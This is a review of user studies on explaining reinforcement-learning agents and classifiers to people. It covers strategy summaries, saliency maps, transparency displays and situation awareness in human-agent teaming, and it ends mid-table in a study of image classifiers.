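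Describing the agent's behaviour in words may be more useful for prediction. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), people watched part of an agent's run, predicted its next action, read an explanation and predicted the action again. They were significantly more accurate after reading explanations from the paper's method, and did about as well as people who read explanations written by human experts. A sentence can give people a rule that they would have to work out for themselves from reward bars. However, people predicted the same action before and after the explanation, so the test doesn't show whether they could predict the agent in new situations.

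Anderson's group later began guiding people through the evidence. In *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues (2021) adapted a review procedure from the US Army. Participants write down what they think the agent should do, watch what it does, explain why it did that and note what they have learned. In a StarCraft II game with a different kind of agent, people who followed the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems with the agent's reasoning, compared with 6.3 for people who had only the same explanations. Those who followed the procedure also found more of the ten known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. The researchers did not test which steps made the difference.

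## Choosing which moments of play to show

The participants in the strategy-game experiment learned about the agent from 14 decisions, and they might have learned more or less from a different 14. Every test of local explanations requires choosing which decisions to show, because an agent makes far more than anyone can review. One way to choose deliberately is to make a strategy summary, a short video of the agent acting in situations that a program has picked out as informative.

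*HIGHLIGHTS* (Amir and Amir, 2018) compares such summaries to the videos that scouting agencies make from an athlete's games. Watching an agent from the beginning is slow, and much of what happens is dull, such as a self-driving car sitting in traffic for an hour. The paper's method, also called HIGHLIGHTS, looks for the moments when the choice of action matters most according to the agent's own Q-values.

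### Ranking three screens

The original importance score of a state s is the gap between the agent's best and worst actions:

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A driver who misses a highway exit can lose a lot of time, so the decision to exit scores high. Choosing between two city streets that lead to the same place equally fast scores close to zero.

Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021), in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, changed the score when they applied it to deep networks playing Atari Pac-Man. They measured the gap between the best action and the second best. These three invented screens show the difference:

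| Screen | Left | Up | Down | Right | Best minus worst | Best minus second best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet junction | 21 | 20 | 20 | 19 | 2 | 1 |
| One ghost, on the right | 20 | 18 | 17 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Ghosts everywhere but the left | 20 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 16 | 14 |

The original score ranks the single ghost first because one of the four moves is disastrous, while the new score ranks the trap first because only one move is any good. Both scores rank the quiet junction last.

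The reason for the change was that Amir and Amir's Pac-Man had at most four moves, while the Atari joystick has nine positions, some of which, such as "left" and "up-left", are interchangeable in many places. Two of the three Atari agents hardly used some of these actions, so they had little experience of them and the Q-values could be arbitrarily low. The worst Q-value on a screen might then mean nothing. But the new score can fail too, because if an agent has learned that "left" and "up-left" both escape the trap, their Q-values will be almost equal and the trap will look unimportant.

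A summary shows a few steps before and after each selected state, since a single frame rarely makes sense alone. In Amir and Amir's experiments, a summary had five 40-step clips taken from 50 games.

The most important moments in a game are often alike, so showing them all wastes clips. Suppose a summary has room for two clips and already contains the trap, with a score of 14, and the single ghost, with a score of 2. In a later game, the agent meets nearly the same trap, with a score of 13. HIGHLIGHTS replaces the single ghost with the second trap, because 13 is more than 2. A variant, HIGHLIGHTS-DIV, compares the new screen only with the most similar one in the summary. Since 13 is less than 14, it leaves out the second trap and keeps the ghost.

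Amir and Amir had people choose the better of two Pac-Man agents that had trained for different lengths of time. People chose correctly more often with HIGHLIGHTS clips than with random clips or the first few clips of play, and the diversity step improved their choices further.

A weakness of the approach is that the agent's own estimates determine what counts as important. If an agent hasn't learned that a situation is dangerous, its Q-values there will be close together, and the summary will probably leave the situation out. *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) adds that the largest gaps tend to show an agent at its best. Someone looking for failures may need clips chosen differently.

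### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Huber and colleagues wanted to know whether saliency maps would add anything to these clips. They made the maps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the Q-value of the chosen action and divides it among the pixels by working backwards through the network. Each neuron hands its share of the Q-value, its relevance, to the neurons that fed into it:

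R_j = Σ_k (z_jk / Σ_i z_ik) R_k

R_k is the relevance of neuron k, and z_jk is neuron j's contribution to neuron k (j's activation times the connecting weight), with negative contributions set to zero. If a neuron has a relevance of 10 and its three inputs contributed 6, 2 and −3, the inputs receive relevances of 7.5, 2.5 and 0. All of a neuron's relevance is divided among its inputs, so the relevance in each layer adds up to the Q-value.

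In Pac-Man, this rule highlighted nearly every object on the screen. The researchers wanted maps that were easier to read, so between the convolutional layers they gave all of a neuron's relevance to its largest contributor. In the example, the first input would get the full 10. The resulting maps concentrated on the area around Pac-Man. Some of that concentration therefore comes from how the researchers chose to draw the maps, not from the agent.

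When the researchers randomised the network's weights, the maps changed, but they depended too little on the last layers, where the network distinguishes between actions. A map could therefore show roughly what the agent was using without showing why it went left rather than right.

### Likely or important moments, with or without maps

The experiment recruited 133 participants online and used three agents. The regular agent learned from the game's normal score. The power-pill agent earned rewards only for eating power pills, and the third agent learned from the normal score plus a large penalty whenever a ghost caught it.

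Participants saw one of four kinds of summary. Two used moments picked at random from 10,000 recorded steps, so they mostly showed common situations. The other two used important moments picked by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. One version in each pair overlaid a green saliency map on the video. Every summary had five clips of about three seconds, with the game score hidden.

For each agent, participants chose up to three objects they thought mattered most to its strategy and described the strategy in their own words. Two of the researchers had written the answer key in advance. For the power-pill agent, choosing power pills or Pac-Man earned a point, and choosing anything else lost one. Pac-Man counted as correct for all three agents because his position was their main source of information. In a second task, participants saw the summaries of two agents and chose which should play for them, once for each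 of the three pairs.

| Summary | Object score, all three agents | Chose the better agent |
|---|---|---|
| Likely moments | 1.50 | 54% |
| Likely moments with maps | 0.73 | 65% |
| Important moments | 2.50 | 70% |
| Important moments with maps | 2.55 | 71% |

Showing people important moments helped them identify the objects, both without maps (p = .008) and with them (p = .00003). It also helped them choose the better agent when there were no maps (p = .014), where people who saw likely moments did barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. With maps, the advantage of important moments in choosing the better agent was small and not significant (p = .18).

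Adding maps did not significantly improve any result, though two differences came close to significance. Among people who saw likely moments, the share of correct choices between agents was 65% with maps and 54% without (p = .062). Among people who saw important moments, the score for written descriptions was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = .088).

Even these p-values make the evidence look stronger than it is, because they come from one-sided tests, which check only whether the maps helped. Two-sided tests, which check for a difference in either direction, would give roughly .12 and .18. The paper reports nine tests of the maps' effects, including those on satisfaction ratings. If the maps had no effect and the tests were independent, two or more of the nine p-values would fall below .1 more than a fifth of the time.

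Among people who saw likely moments, maps lowered the average object score from 1.50 to 0.73. The paper used the same one-sided test of whether maps helped, so it reports p = .965, which corresponds to about .07 in a two-sided test. The evidence that maps made people worse at this task is therefore about as strong as the evidence that they helped anywhere else.

The improvement in the written descriptions was also of limited use. It came mainly from people writing that the agent paid attention to the area around Pac-Man, which the maps showed plainly and which earned a point for every agent. Because this was equally true of all three agents, it couldn't help anyone tell them apart, and knowing it does little to help predict where any of them would go next.

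### Why the choice of clips mattered more

The three agents look much the same while they are eating pellets in an empty corridor. They differ at particular moments, such as after Pac-Man eats a power pill and the ghosts turn blue. The regular agent then tends to chase the ghosts, while the power-pill agent has no reason to. People can see this difference in a clip of that moment, but not in a map over the empty corridor, however accurate the map is.

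The participants' answers fit this account. People who saw important moments were more likely to name the agents' actual goals, while people who saw maps were more likely to mention Pac-Man's surroundings. Towers's experiment also fits, since clips of similar situations revealed the agents' goals and saliency maps didn't. But important moments tend to feature power pills and ghosts, so some of the advantage may come from participants simply listing whatever stood out in the clips.

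Huber and colleagues suggest several reasons why the maps helped people so little. The highlighting moved with the video and was hard to follow, even though people could pause. Most participants never mentioned it when they justified their answers. Others misread it. In pilot studies, some people thought an agent was good because its attention was spread over the screen, when it hadn't yet learned what to look at. Game maps are also harder to interpret than maps of photographs, because the viewer must work out how the highlighted area affects a long sequence of moves, not just which object a classifier used.

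Experience with AI may help people use the maps. Participants who had studied or researched AI chose the better agent more often with maps than without, but each group had only four or five such participants.

The experiment may also have tested the maps on information they didn't contain. The agents had different goals, but all three mostly used the area around Pac-Man. A fairer test would use agents that pursue the same goal using different information, like the overfit Breakout agents with their hint pixels. The researchers suggest varying the agents in ways that don't depend on their goals.

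### Later tests of summaries

The advantage of showing important moments depends on the game. Septon and colleagues also varied the choice of moments in their reward-bar experiments. In Pac-Man, people identified the agents' priorities better from HIGHLIGHTS clips than from random ones (p = .002). In highway driving, the difference was not significant, perhaps because the agents had fewer distinct ways to behave. When people also saw reward bars, the choice of moments made no significant overall difference in either game.

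The choice of moments may have mattered when an agent's priorities were close. One highway agent earned 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People judged its priorities correctly 55% of the time with bars for important moments and 44% with bars for random ones. With clips alone, the figures were 26% and 18%. The uncertainty around each figure is large, so this is weak evidence.

More recently, researchers have tried to automate the interpretation of clips. In *From Actions to Words*, Admoni, Hallak and colleagues (2026) used a program to turn 50 recorded runs of an agent into step-by-step text, then had a language model summarize the agent's behaviour. One agent had to find a key and unlock a door but could see only the squares next to its own. According to the summary, it kept to the wall on its right until it met an obstacle.

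Of 192 participants, 75.5% preferred the written summaries to HIGHLIGHTS-DIV clips. But when people matched a summary to one of three videos, they did about equally well with either format, and better than guessing with both. *SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports p-values between .31 and .41 for the three questions. For the short-sighted agent, people with the written summary were more confident (p = .0008) but not significantly more accurate.

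Written summaries can also make false claims about an agent, which clips can't. Six experts checked the summaries of the simpler agents, with three experts per agent. For one agent, all three rejected a claim that it frequently looked for walls. Such errors were rare, and the summaries came from GPT-4 Turbo, which is now well behind the best models. Admoni's group suggests pairing each claim with a clip of the agent doing what the claim describes.

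*Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Boggess, Kraus and Feng, 2026) extends summaries to teams of agents, where people also need to know which agent does what and in which order. In the user study in the paper's 2025 preprint, 20 people answered questions about the team's coordination better with these summaries than with a simpler kind. This supports the idea that a summary's content matters, though the study didn't compare summaries with saliency maps.

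### Critical states and taking control

An operator has to decide when to step in, and Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, tested summaries for that purpose. They call a state critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

max Q(s, a) − mean Q(s, a) > t

where t is a threshold. The three invented screens score 1, 5.75 and 11.25, so with a threshold of 5 both screens with ghosts are critical. The researchers also give a version for agents that choose actions with some randomness: a state is critical if the agent's choice there is nearly certain. For this to work, training has to reward the agent for acting randomly wherever it can afford to. Otherwise the agent may act with certainty everywhere, and every state will look critical.

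The idea is that a passenger who has seen which states a self-driving car treats as critical can notice which ones are missing. If the car brakes for pedestrians on crosswalks but no critical state shows a pedestrian crossing elsewhere, the passenger should be ready to take over.

People were not very good at noticing missing critical states. In a first experiment, 72 people either saw made-up sets of critical states for a Pong player, some with a planted error, or only read that the player won 95% of the time. A wrong move in a critical state sharply reduced their trust (p < .0001), but leaving out a critical state that the player should have recognised did not significantly reduce it. This is a problem for any summary that relies on the agent's own Q-values, because an omission is the only sign in such a summary that the agent has failed to learn about a danger.

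The second experiment used two real driving policies, one trained for longer than the other. They crashed about equally often, once every 700 steps and once every 640, but the less-trained policy failed in some simple traffic situations that the other handled. Sixty people saw either ten critical states for each policy, ten random states or a minute of ordinary driving. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations.

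Only the people who had seen critical states were significantly more inclined to take over from the worse policy than from the better one (p = .001). They also rated the worse policy lower on trust, but that difference was not statistically significant.

This is encouraging for choosing between policies, but less so for deciding when to intervene. The main test pooled seven situations, including some that the worse policy could handle, so it doesn't show that people would have stepped in at the right moments. People who saw critical states were also less inclined to take over from either policy than people in the other two groups were. Some of that extra trust in the worse policy may have been misplaced.

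### What the viewer already expects

A moment can be important without being informative. On the invented screen with ghosts everywhere but the left, anyone who knows Pac-Man would go left, so they learn almost nothing from seeing a competent agent do it. A paper in the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) criticises importance scores for this reason and proposes choosing clips with a model of what the viewer already believes. Such a method might skip the trap and show the agent ignoring a cherry, which surprised most of Iyer's participants.

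This matters most for predicting an agent's next move, which the experiments with HIGHLIGHTS clips didn't test. Huber and colleagues describe two earlier studies that did, using summaries designed to let a viewer reconstruct the agent's policy. People predicted actions better when the summaries were based on a more accurate model of how they learn from examples. But people seemed to learn differently in different settings, so a method that works well for one game may not suit another.

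## Working with an agent in real time: Minecraft and supervisory control

People shown clips and saliency maps could usually study them at their own pace. Someone working alongside an agent has to keep track of it while doing their own job, and reading an explanation takes attention away from that job.

This person needs what researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call situation awareness. Mica Endsley's definition has three levels. At level 1, people perceive what is around them, such as a ghost two squares from Pac-Man. At level 2, they comprehend what it means, for example that the agent is fleeing the ghost. At level 3, they project what will happen next, such as a left turn at the junction. Level 3 is close to forward simulation, except that people have to do it in the middle of a task.

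The usual test of awareness is to freeze the simulation at an unexpected moment, blank the screen and ask factual questions. People can't look up the answers, so the test measures what they already had in mind. But the interruptions also disrupt their work, so Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues measured awareness in one experiment and teamwork in another in *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2021).

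### Watching the Minecraft agent

Both experiments used Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build things with them. A person and an agent had to build an 89-part house as quickly as possible. The agent could collect wood and stone and craft tools, but only the person could build. They shared materials through a chest and could not talk, though the person could see the agent's view in a corner of the screen.

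The researchers wrote the agent's policy by hand as a pair of small decision trees. One tree guessed what the person was doing, and the other used that guess and a few other facts to choose the agent's next job. Each tree had four possible outcomes, and the one for choosing jobs changed as the house progressed. An invented tree of this kind might look like this:

| Is the person chopping wood? | Second question | Agent's next job |
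|---|---|---|
| Yes | Does the agent have a pickaxe? Yes | Mine cobblestone |
| Yes | Does the agent have a pickaxe? No | Craft a pickaxe |
| No | Is the chest short of wood? Yes | Chop birch |
| No | Is the chest short of wood? No | Mine andesite |

In the first experiment, 48 people watched about ten minutes of play under each of three conditions. In one, they saw no explanation. In another, they saw a short status phrase, such as "Mine Cobblestone", and a phrase giving the agent's guess about the person. In the third, they saw both trees in full, with the active branches highlighted.

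Play froze every two minutes for multiple-choice questions, all of which Paleja and colleagues list in an appendix. People might have to say how much wood was in the chest, for perception, or whether the agent took into account that the person was crafting, for comprehension. For projection, they had to say what the agent would do next, or what would have to be true for it to mine cobblestone.

Neither explanation improved perception. Both improved comprehension, but the tree helped more than the phrase. Only the tree significantly improved projection compared with no explanation (p < .05).

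Paleja's group concludes that seeing both players' views was enough for perception. The choice of questions may also have mattered, since ten of the twelve perception questions were about quantities of materials, which the explanations were not designed to show. The comprehension and projection questions suited the tree much better. In the invented example, anyone who remembers the first row knows what makes the agent mine cobblestone. The experiment therefore shows that people can read a small tree and remember it briefly, which would be useful to an operator, but not that they could still predict the agent once the tree was gone.

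### Building the house together

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours of Minecraft experience built the house alone and then three times with the agent. The researchers told them they would work with three different agents, but it was the same agent each time and only the explanation changed. Half saw explanations of both trees, and the other half saw only how the agent chose its jobs. Their solo building times fell into two clusters, so the researchers divided them into 17 experts and 13 novices.

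Novices finished faster with the status phrase than with either the tree or no explanation (both p < .05). The tree gave them no significant benefit. Experts were slower with explanations than without them (p of about .04), and those who saw both trees explained were slower than those who saw only one.

People still rated the agent as more intelligent and a better teammate when they were shown its tree than when they got no explanation. Those who saw only how it chose its jobs also trusted it more with the tree than without it.

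Paleja and colleagues suggest that experts already had a good idea of what the agent would do, so reading about it took more time than it saved. This is plausible, because the researchers had adjusted the agent in a 30-person pilot to make it highly cooperative, and it fits Yang's theory that people begin by expecting an AI to act as they would. The evidence for overload is less consistent, since people's ratings of how demanding the task was did not differ significantly with or without explanations. The groups were also small, and the researchers used the data to divide people into experts and novices, so the opposite effects need confirming in a new experiment.

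The tree gave observers the best idea of the agent's next job but didn't help people build. One possible reason is that the observers, unlike the builders, had nothing else to do. Another is that knowing the agent's next job may help little in this task, because it saves time only when the person would otherwise have fetched the same materials. The experiments can't distinguish between these explanations, because the researchers did not test the builders' awareness.

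### What carries over to saliency maps

Neither explanation was a saliency map. The status phrase gives the agent's current job without the reason for it. The highlighted branch of the tree is closer to an attribution explanation, because it picks out the few facts that decided the job, but the tree also shows the other branches. In the invented example, a person chopping wood can see from the tree that the agent will fetch birch if the person stops while the chest is short of wood. A saliency map over the same scene might highlight the person and the pickaxe, but it would not show what the agent would do if the person stopped.

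So the improvement in projection is little reason to expect the same from saliency maps. The tree was also an unusually good explanation, because it was the agent's actual policy and had only four outcomes. A complete account of a deep network's policy would be too large to show in the corner of a screen.

The drawbacks probably do carry over. A map that changes with every frame takes at least as much attention as a small tree, and Anderson's participants took longest when they were given the most information, even though they were only observing. The gap between ratings and performance could also arise with any explanation that makes an agent seem more capable.

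### What operators' displays show

Outside machine learning, researchers have mostly studied displays designed for operators of vehicles, aircraft and industrial plants. They call an agent transparent if the display shows what it is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, describe a widely used model of this, first published in 2014. It has three levels of its own, which correspond to Endsley's:

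| Level | What the person does (Endsley) | What the display shows (transparency model) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Perceives | The agent's current state, goals and plans |
| 2 | Comprehends | The agent's reasoning and the constraints it considers |
| 3 | Projects | Predicted outcomes, the chance of success and the uncertainty |

Each of Endsley's levels builds on the one before, but a display can include any combination of the three kinds of information. A saliency map would count as level 2. Anderson's reward bars also provide level 3 information, because they show what the agent expects to gain or lose.

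*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with people directing unmanned vehicles in the air, on land and at sea. For each mission, an agent recommended a plan and offered an alternative. Participants completed eight missions with each of three displays. The simplest showed the basic plan, the next added the agent's reasoning, and the fullest added predictions and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

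Someone who always accepted the recommendation would have been right 62.5% of the time. People chose better as the display included more information, and with the fullest display they were best at accepting right recommendations and rejecting wrong ones. They also trusted the agent more, but their workload and response times did not increase.

This result is much better than those of most of the game experiments, possibly because of the task. The participants had information that the agent had not used, and the display let them check its reasoning against that information. Suppose the agent recommends the fastest boat, but an intelligence report makes it more important to cover a wide area. An operator who sees that the agent chose the boat for its speed can tell what is wrong with the plan without knowing how the agent would behave in other missions.

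In a replication that Chen and colleagues describe, Stowers and colleagues separated the uncertainty from the predictions. People again did best with the most information, but this time they took longer to respond. According to the DST Group, an Australian defence research organisation, participants in Mercado's original experiment found the system more usable when it showed the agent's reasoning and uncertainty, but those in the replication found it less usable when it showed the uncertainty.

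In a third experiment, which used the freeze test, people watched a simulated robot carry supplies for a squad of soldiers while they looked out for threats. Adding predictions to a display that already showed the robot's reasons helped people understand its reasoning and project its future state. As in Minecraft, extra information did not affect perception. Adding information about uncertainty brought no further benefit.

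### Dense fog ahead

An explanation can work well when it names just one observation. In another experiment that Chen and colleagues review, people guided a convoy while an agent called RoboLeader recommended route changes. One group saw only the recommendation, a second also saw a short reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third saw the reason and the age of the information, as in "Dense Fog ahead, 1 hour".

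With the short reason, people chose better routes and were less complacent (less inclined to go along with the agent without checking), and their workload did not increase. When the age of the information was added, they did about as badly as people who saw no reason. Chen's group suggests that the time was hard to interpret. It might have meant that the fog had probably cleared, or just that the report was an hour old.

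"Dense Fog ahead" is in effect an attribution explanation in words, but it also tells people why the input matters, because everyone knows that fog is bad for driving. When a patch is highlighted on a game screen, viewers often have to work out the reason themselves.

The benefit depended on what else people knew. In a second experiment, participants had information about both the original route and the suggested one, instead of only the original. There, the reasons did little to help anyone, and seemed to make performance worse among people who described themselves as prone to complacency.

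### Seventeen experiments on transparency

van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, searched for experiments of this kind in safety-critical work. They screened 1,575 papers and kept 17. The results depended on what people had to do:

| The person's job | Studies | Performance with more transparency | Workload with more transparency |
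|---|---|---|---|
| Respond to the agent's proposals | 6 | Mostly better decisions, but mixed response times | No change found |
| Supervise the agent and step in | 5 | Mostly better | Mostly lower, but higher in one study |
| Only watch the agent | 6 | Rarely measured | No clear pattern |

Transparency did not make people's decisions about proposals less accurate in any study, which is encouraging for displays that support a particular decision. The review found no clear benefit from transparency when people only watched an agent, which is closer to what most participants in the saliency experiments did.

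Where the information appears may matter as much as what it is. The review includes three experiments by Skraaning and Jamieson with licensed nuclear plant operators. In the first two, the extra information concerned individual pieces of automatic equipment, and much of it appeared beside that equipment on the normal displays. Operators responded faster and found the task less complex. In the third, they supervised an agent that ran the whole plant, and separate displays showed what it was doing. Operators noticed fewer problems in the plant with these displays than without them. van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that the separate displays drew attention away from the plant. The reward bars in the strategy game and the panels in Minecraft also sat apart from the main view. A saliency map can avoid this separation by lying over the scene, but it can also obscure what it covers.

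The review's evidence is limited. Of its 17 studies, only nine measured situation awareness, and only five measured it together with workload and performance. Twelve used students or members of the public instead of people who do the job, and sample sizes ranged from 10 to 176. Some papers reported too few statistics to combine the results, so the review mostly counts which effects appeared and can't estimate their size. It also left out technical reports, where experiments that found no effect may be more likely to appear.

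The results also depended on how researchers measured awareness. In one study, transparency improved people's scores on the freeze test but not on a questionnaire about their own awareness. The review suggests the questionnaire may measure confidence more than awareness.

### Errors people can allow for

People can also anticipate an agent without explanation if its behaviour is regular enough. Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues (2021), in *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours*, tested this with 30 people in a game about defending cities from falling missiles. An agent aimed the gun, but the person could take over aiming at any time, and only the person could fire.

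The agents differed in accuracy and in the kind of mistakes they made. In simulations without a person, two of them hit about 70% of the missiles and the other two about 30%. Within each pair, one agent's aim was off in a consistent direction, such as above and to the right of the target, with some random variation, while the other's errors were entirely random. People played three 90-second rounds with each agent and, for comparison, three without an agent.

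| Agent | Missiles destroyed | Time the person spent aiming, per round | Reported workload | Trust, from 1 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 25.1 s | | |
| More accurate, consistent errors | 82% | 5.3 s | 9.6 | 7.8 |
| More accurate, random errors | 72% | 10.6 s | 11.6 | 6.3 |
| Less accurate, consistent errors | 60% | 24.2 s | 14.6 | 2.2 |
| Less accurate, random errors | 58% | 27.7 s | 15.5 | 2.2 |

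With the more accurate agents, consistent errors led to significantly better results than random ones on every measure in the table. People destroyed 82% of the missiles when the errors were consistent, well above what either they or the agent managed alone. They destroyed 72% when the errors were random, about what the agent managed alone. Someone who knows that the agent always aims too high can allow for it, which isn't possible with random misses.

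Consistency helped much less when the agent was usually wrong. It slightly reduced workload (p = .047) but did not significantly affect trust or the number of missiles destroyed. People who played with a usually wrong agent, whether consistent or not, did no better than people playing alone.

The comparison assumes that the two agents in each pair are equally accurate, but the researchers' only check was that accuracy did not differ significantly in simulations. A constant offset is also about the simplest pattern an agent could have. Still, people learned to work with it in four and a half minutes of play, without any on-screen explanation. An engineer who wants operators to anticipate an agent could therefore try making its behaviour more regular before adding explanations.

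### Six displays in the missile game

Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey (2022), in *Comparing Levels and Types of Situational-Awareness based Agent Transparency in Human-Agent Collaboration*, added explanations to a version of the game in which 30% of the missiles would miss the cities and drifting clouds hid part of the screen. They divided 180 people into six groups, each with a different display. Everyone played under four conditions: alone, with only an aiming agent that made the right decision 80% of the time, with only the display, and with both.

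The table shows, in percentage points, how people's results with only the display differed from their results when playing alone. The researchers assigned each display to a level of the transparency model.

| Display | Level | Threatening missiles destroyed | Share of hits that were threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangles on threats, green shapes on the rest | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Numbers giving the order of priority | 1 | +4 | +5 |
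| Squares that are larger and more solid for bigger threats | 2 | +7 | +1 |
| Lines showing where the missiles are heading | 2 | +3 | +5 |
| The agent's planned route from target to target | 3 | −9 | −1 |
| A graph of recent performance | 3 | 0 | +2 |

The table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that level 1 explanations led to better performance. Only one of the two level 1 displays helped, while both level 2 displays did. Each level had only two designs, which differed in many other ways, so the experiment can't separate the effect of a level from the quality of a particular design.

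The squares are the closest of the six to a saliency map, since they highlight the parts of the scene that matter most according to the agent. People who saw them had the largest increase in the number of threatening missiles they destroyed. But like the highlighted pieces in Puri's chess puzzles, the squares helped with the task itself, by showing people what to shoot. Nobody had to predict what the agent would do.

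People did worst when they saw the agent's planned route, even though the route shows its next action most directly. They did the aiming themselves in these sessions, so the route was of limited use and may have distracted them. When the agent also did the aiming, people who saw its route took over less often than people with three of the other displays. All six groups performed better with the aiming agent than without it, whether or not they saw an explanation. Neither workload nor self-rated situation awareness differed significantly between the displays.

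### Questions about a team of robots

An operator may have to follow several agents, each acting on its own observations with no central controller, so the order of events can change from one run to the next. Besides the summaries described earlier, *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* offers answers to questions about when robots do a task, why they don't, and what they do afterwards.

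The method works from records of many simulated runs. Suppose robots 2 and 4 have to do task C together. If task A comes before C in every run, the method's answer is that A must be complete before they can do C. If other robots do task B separately, the records may not show whether B came before or after C, so the answer adds that B may need to be complete as well. A simpler method, used for comparison, explains each robot separately and merges the results, and it never marks a requirement as uncertain.

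In the user study, 21 people used both kinds of explanation to answer prediction questions about a search-and-rescue team. For the "why not" questions, they read why a task had failed on one map and then made a prediction for another, so the explanation didn't directly give them the answer. They answered significantly more questions correctly with the new explanations for all three types of question, and they took no longer.

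The average improvements were between two and three standard deviations, which is extremely large for an experiment on explanations. They were probably this large because the simpler explanations often lacked what people needed. According to the paper, those explanations can omit tasks that depend on several robots and include conditions that don't matter. The result is good evidence that an explanation of a team has to cover how its members depend on each other. But people answered a survey at their own pace, whereas an operator would have to read the explanations while the robots were moving.

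### Spoken and written explanations in a shared kitchen

*Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Fernandes and Sardinha, 2026) tested explanations during live play with an agent that had learned its policy, unlike the Minecraft agent, whose policy was written by hand. The players used Overcooked-AI, a game in which two cooks prepare soup in a cramped kitchen. One part of the agent picks a subtask, such as putting an onion in a pot, and another part carries it out. The explanations only announced the subtask, much like Minecraft's status phrases.

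In pilot tests, announcing every choice overwhelmed people because the agent could change its subtask at every step. The researchers therefore limited announcements to moments that mattered for coordination, such as when the person was blocking the agent's path, and left at least six seconds between them. Of the 38 participants, 14 read the announcements on the screen, 10 heard them and 14 received none.

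People without explanations scored 125 points on average, compared with 114 for those with them, but the difference was not significant (p = .136). Given how much scores varied, the explanations could lower scores by about 25 points, raise them by about 4, or have any effect in between. A large benefit is therefore unlikely for players like these, most of whom were experienced gamers. The result is in the same direction as the one for Minecraft experts.

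Speech and text led to almost the same scores. Several people who had the text said they didn't notice it until later sessions, while nobody reported failing to notice the speech.

People who heard the explanations also improved fastest, by 11.2 points per session, compared with 8.0 for people who read them and 5.4 for people who got none. Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that explanations may help people adapt to the agent, but the differences were not significant. If the groups finished at about the same level, as the paper describes, those who improved fastest must have started lowest. Hearing the explanations may have distracted them at first, and their faster improvement may just have been recovery from that.

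The agent sometimes announced one subtask and then switched to another before finishing it. The announcement was accurate when made, but a person who planned around it would have been in the wrong place. When an agent switches subtasks this often, an explanation of its current decision may be out of date before anyone can use it. The hand-written agent in Minecraft finished each job before choosing the next, so its status phrase stayed true for longer.

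## Predicting the outputs of classifiers and language models

An announcement goes out of date because the agent keeps acting, and in Pac-Man one unexpected turn changes every screen that follows. An image classifier is finished once it has labeled a photograph, as is a language model once it has answered a single yes-or-no question. Predictions about these systems are much easier to test because the next input doesn't depend on the last output. An experimenter can show everyone the same inputs, choose how many of them the system gets wrong, and check each prediction against a recorded output.

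These tests, though, leave out much of what makes an agent hard to anticipate, such as having to infer its goal from a series of moves or judge whether an early mistake will matter later. As with competent game agents, people can often predict a good classifier's outputs without knowing how it works, so a useful test has to include many of its mistakes.

### Photographs of cats and horses

Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, asked 64 people with technical backgrounds to predict whether a network would report a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs. For each one, participants saw 12 similar photographs with the network's answers. The network had correctly reported the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and reported an animal that wasn't there in the other three. Half the participants also saw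 saliency maps for the examples, made with layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that Huber's group used for Pac-Man. Nobody saw a map for the photograph they were making a prediction about, so the maps couldn't reveal the network's answer.

People with maps were right 60.7% of the time, compared with 55.1% for people without them (p = .045). Showing the network's numerical scores made no significant difference. But the network reported the animal in 10 of the 14 photographs, so someone who always answered "yes" would have been right 71% of the time, more often than the average participant with maps.

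The main reason seems to be that people expected the network to be right. They predicted a correct answer in 67.3% of cases, but the network was correct in only 42.9%. Across all participants, predictions were accurate 79.4% of the time for photographs where the network correctly found the animal, 46.9% where it reported one that wasn't there, and 36.7% where it missed one.

The maps had a much larger effect on what people noticed. When participants listed the features they thought the network was sensitive to, 83.9% of those named by people with maps were things a map can highlight, such as legs, ears or an outline, compared with 54.6% for people without maps. But people can know that legs matter without knowing how far the score will fall when tall grass hides them. Lighting and contrast may also affect the output, but they have no location for a map to highlight. When the network missed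 an animal, the map was nearly blank, so it gave people little help with the mistakes they found hardest to predict.

### Huskies, leaves and foxes

How much a map helps depends heavily on the task. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) collected data from 1,150 people online and, after screening, analysed data from about 240 people for each of three pairs of categories. Participants studied five images with the classifier's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new images. They repeated this twice with other images. Any explanations were shown only with the images they studied.

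The first classifier told huskies from wolves using the background, such as snow or grass. The second sorted leaves from two plant families that non-experts can't tell apart by shape. The third often confused kit foxes with red foxes. The first and third classifiers were each wrong on half the images.

Different groups of people saw maps from six attribution methods. Another group saw maps that marked visually striking regions without using the classifier, to control for the possibility that any colourful map makes people pay more attention. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions, averaged over the three tests. Bold marks a significant improvement over no explanation.

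| Explanation while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 75 | 60 |
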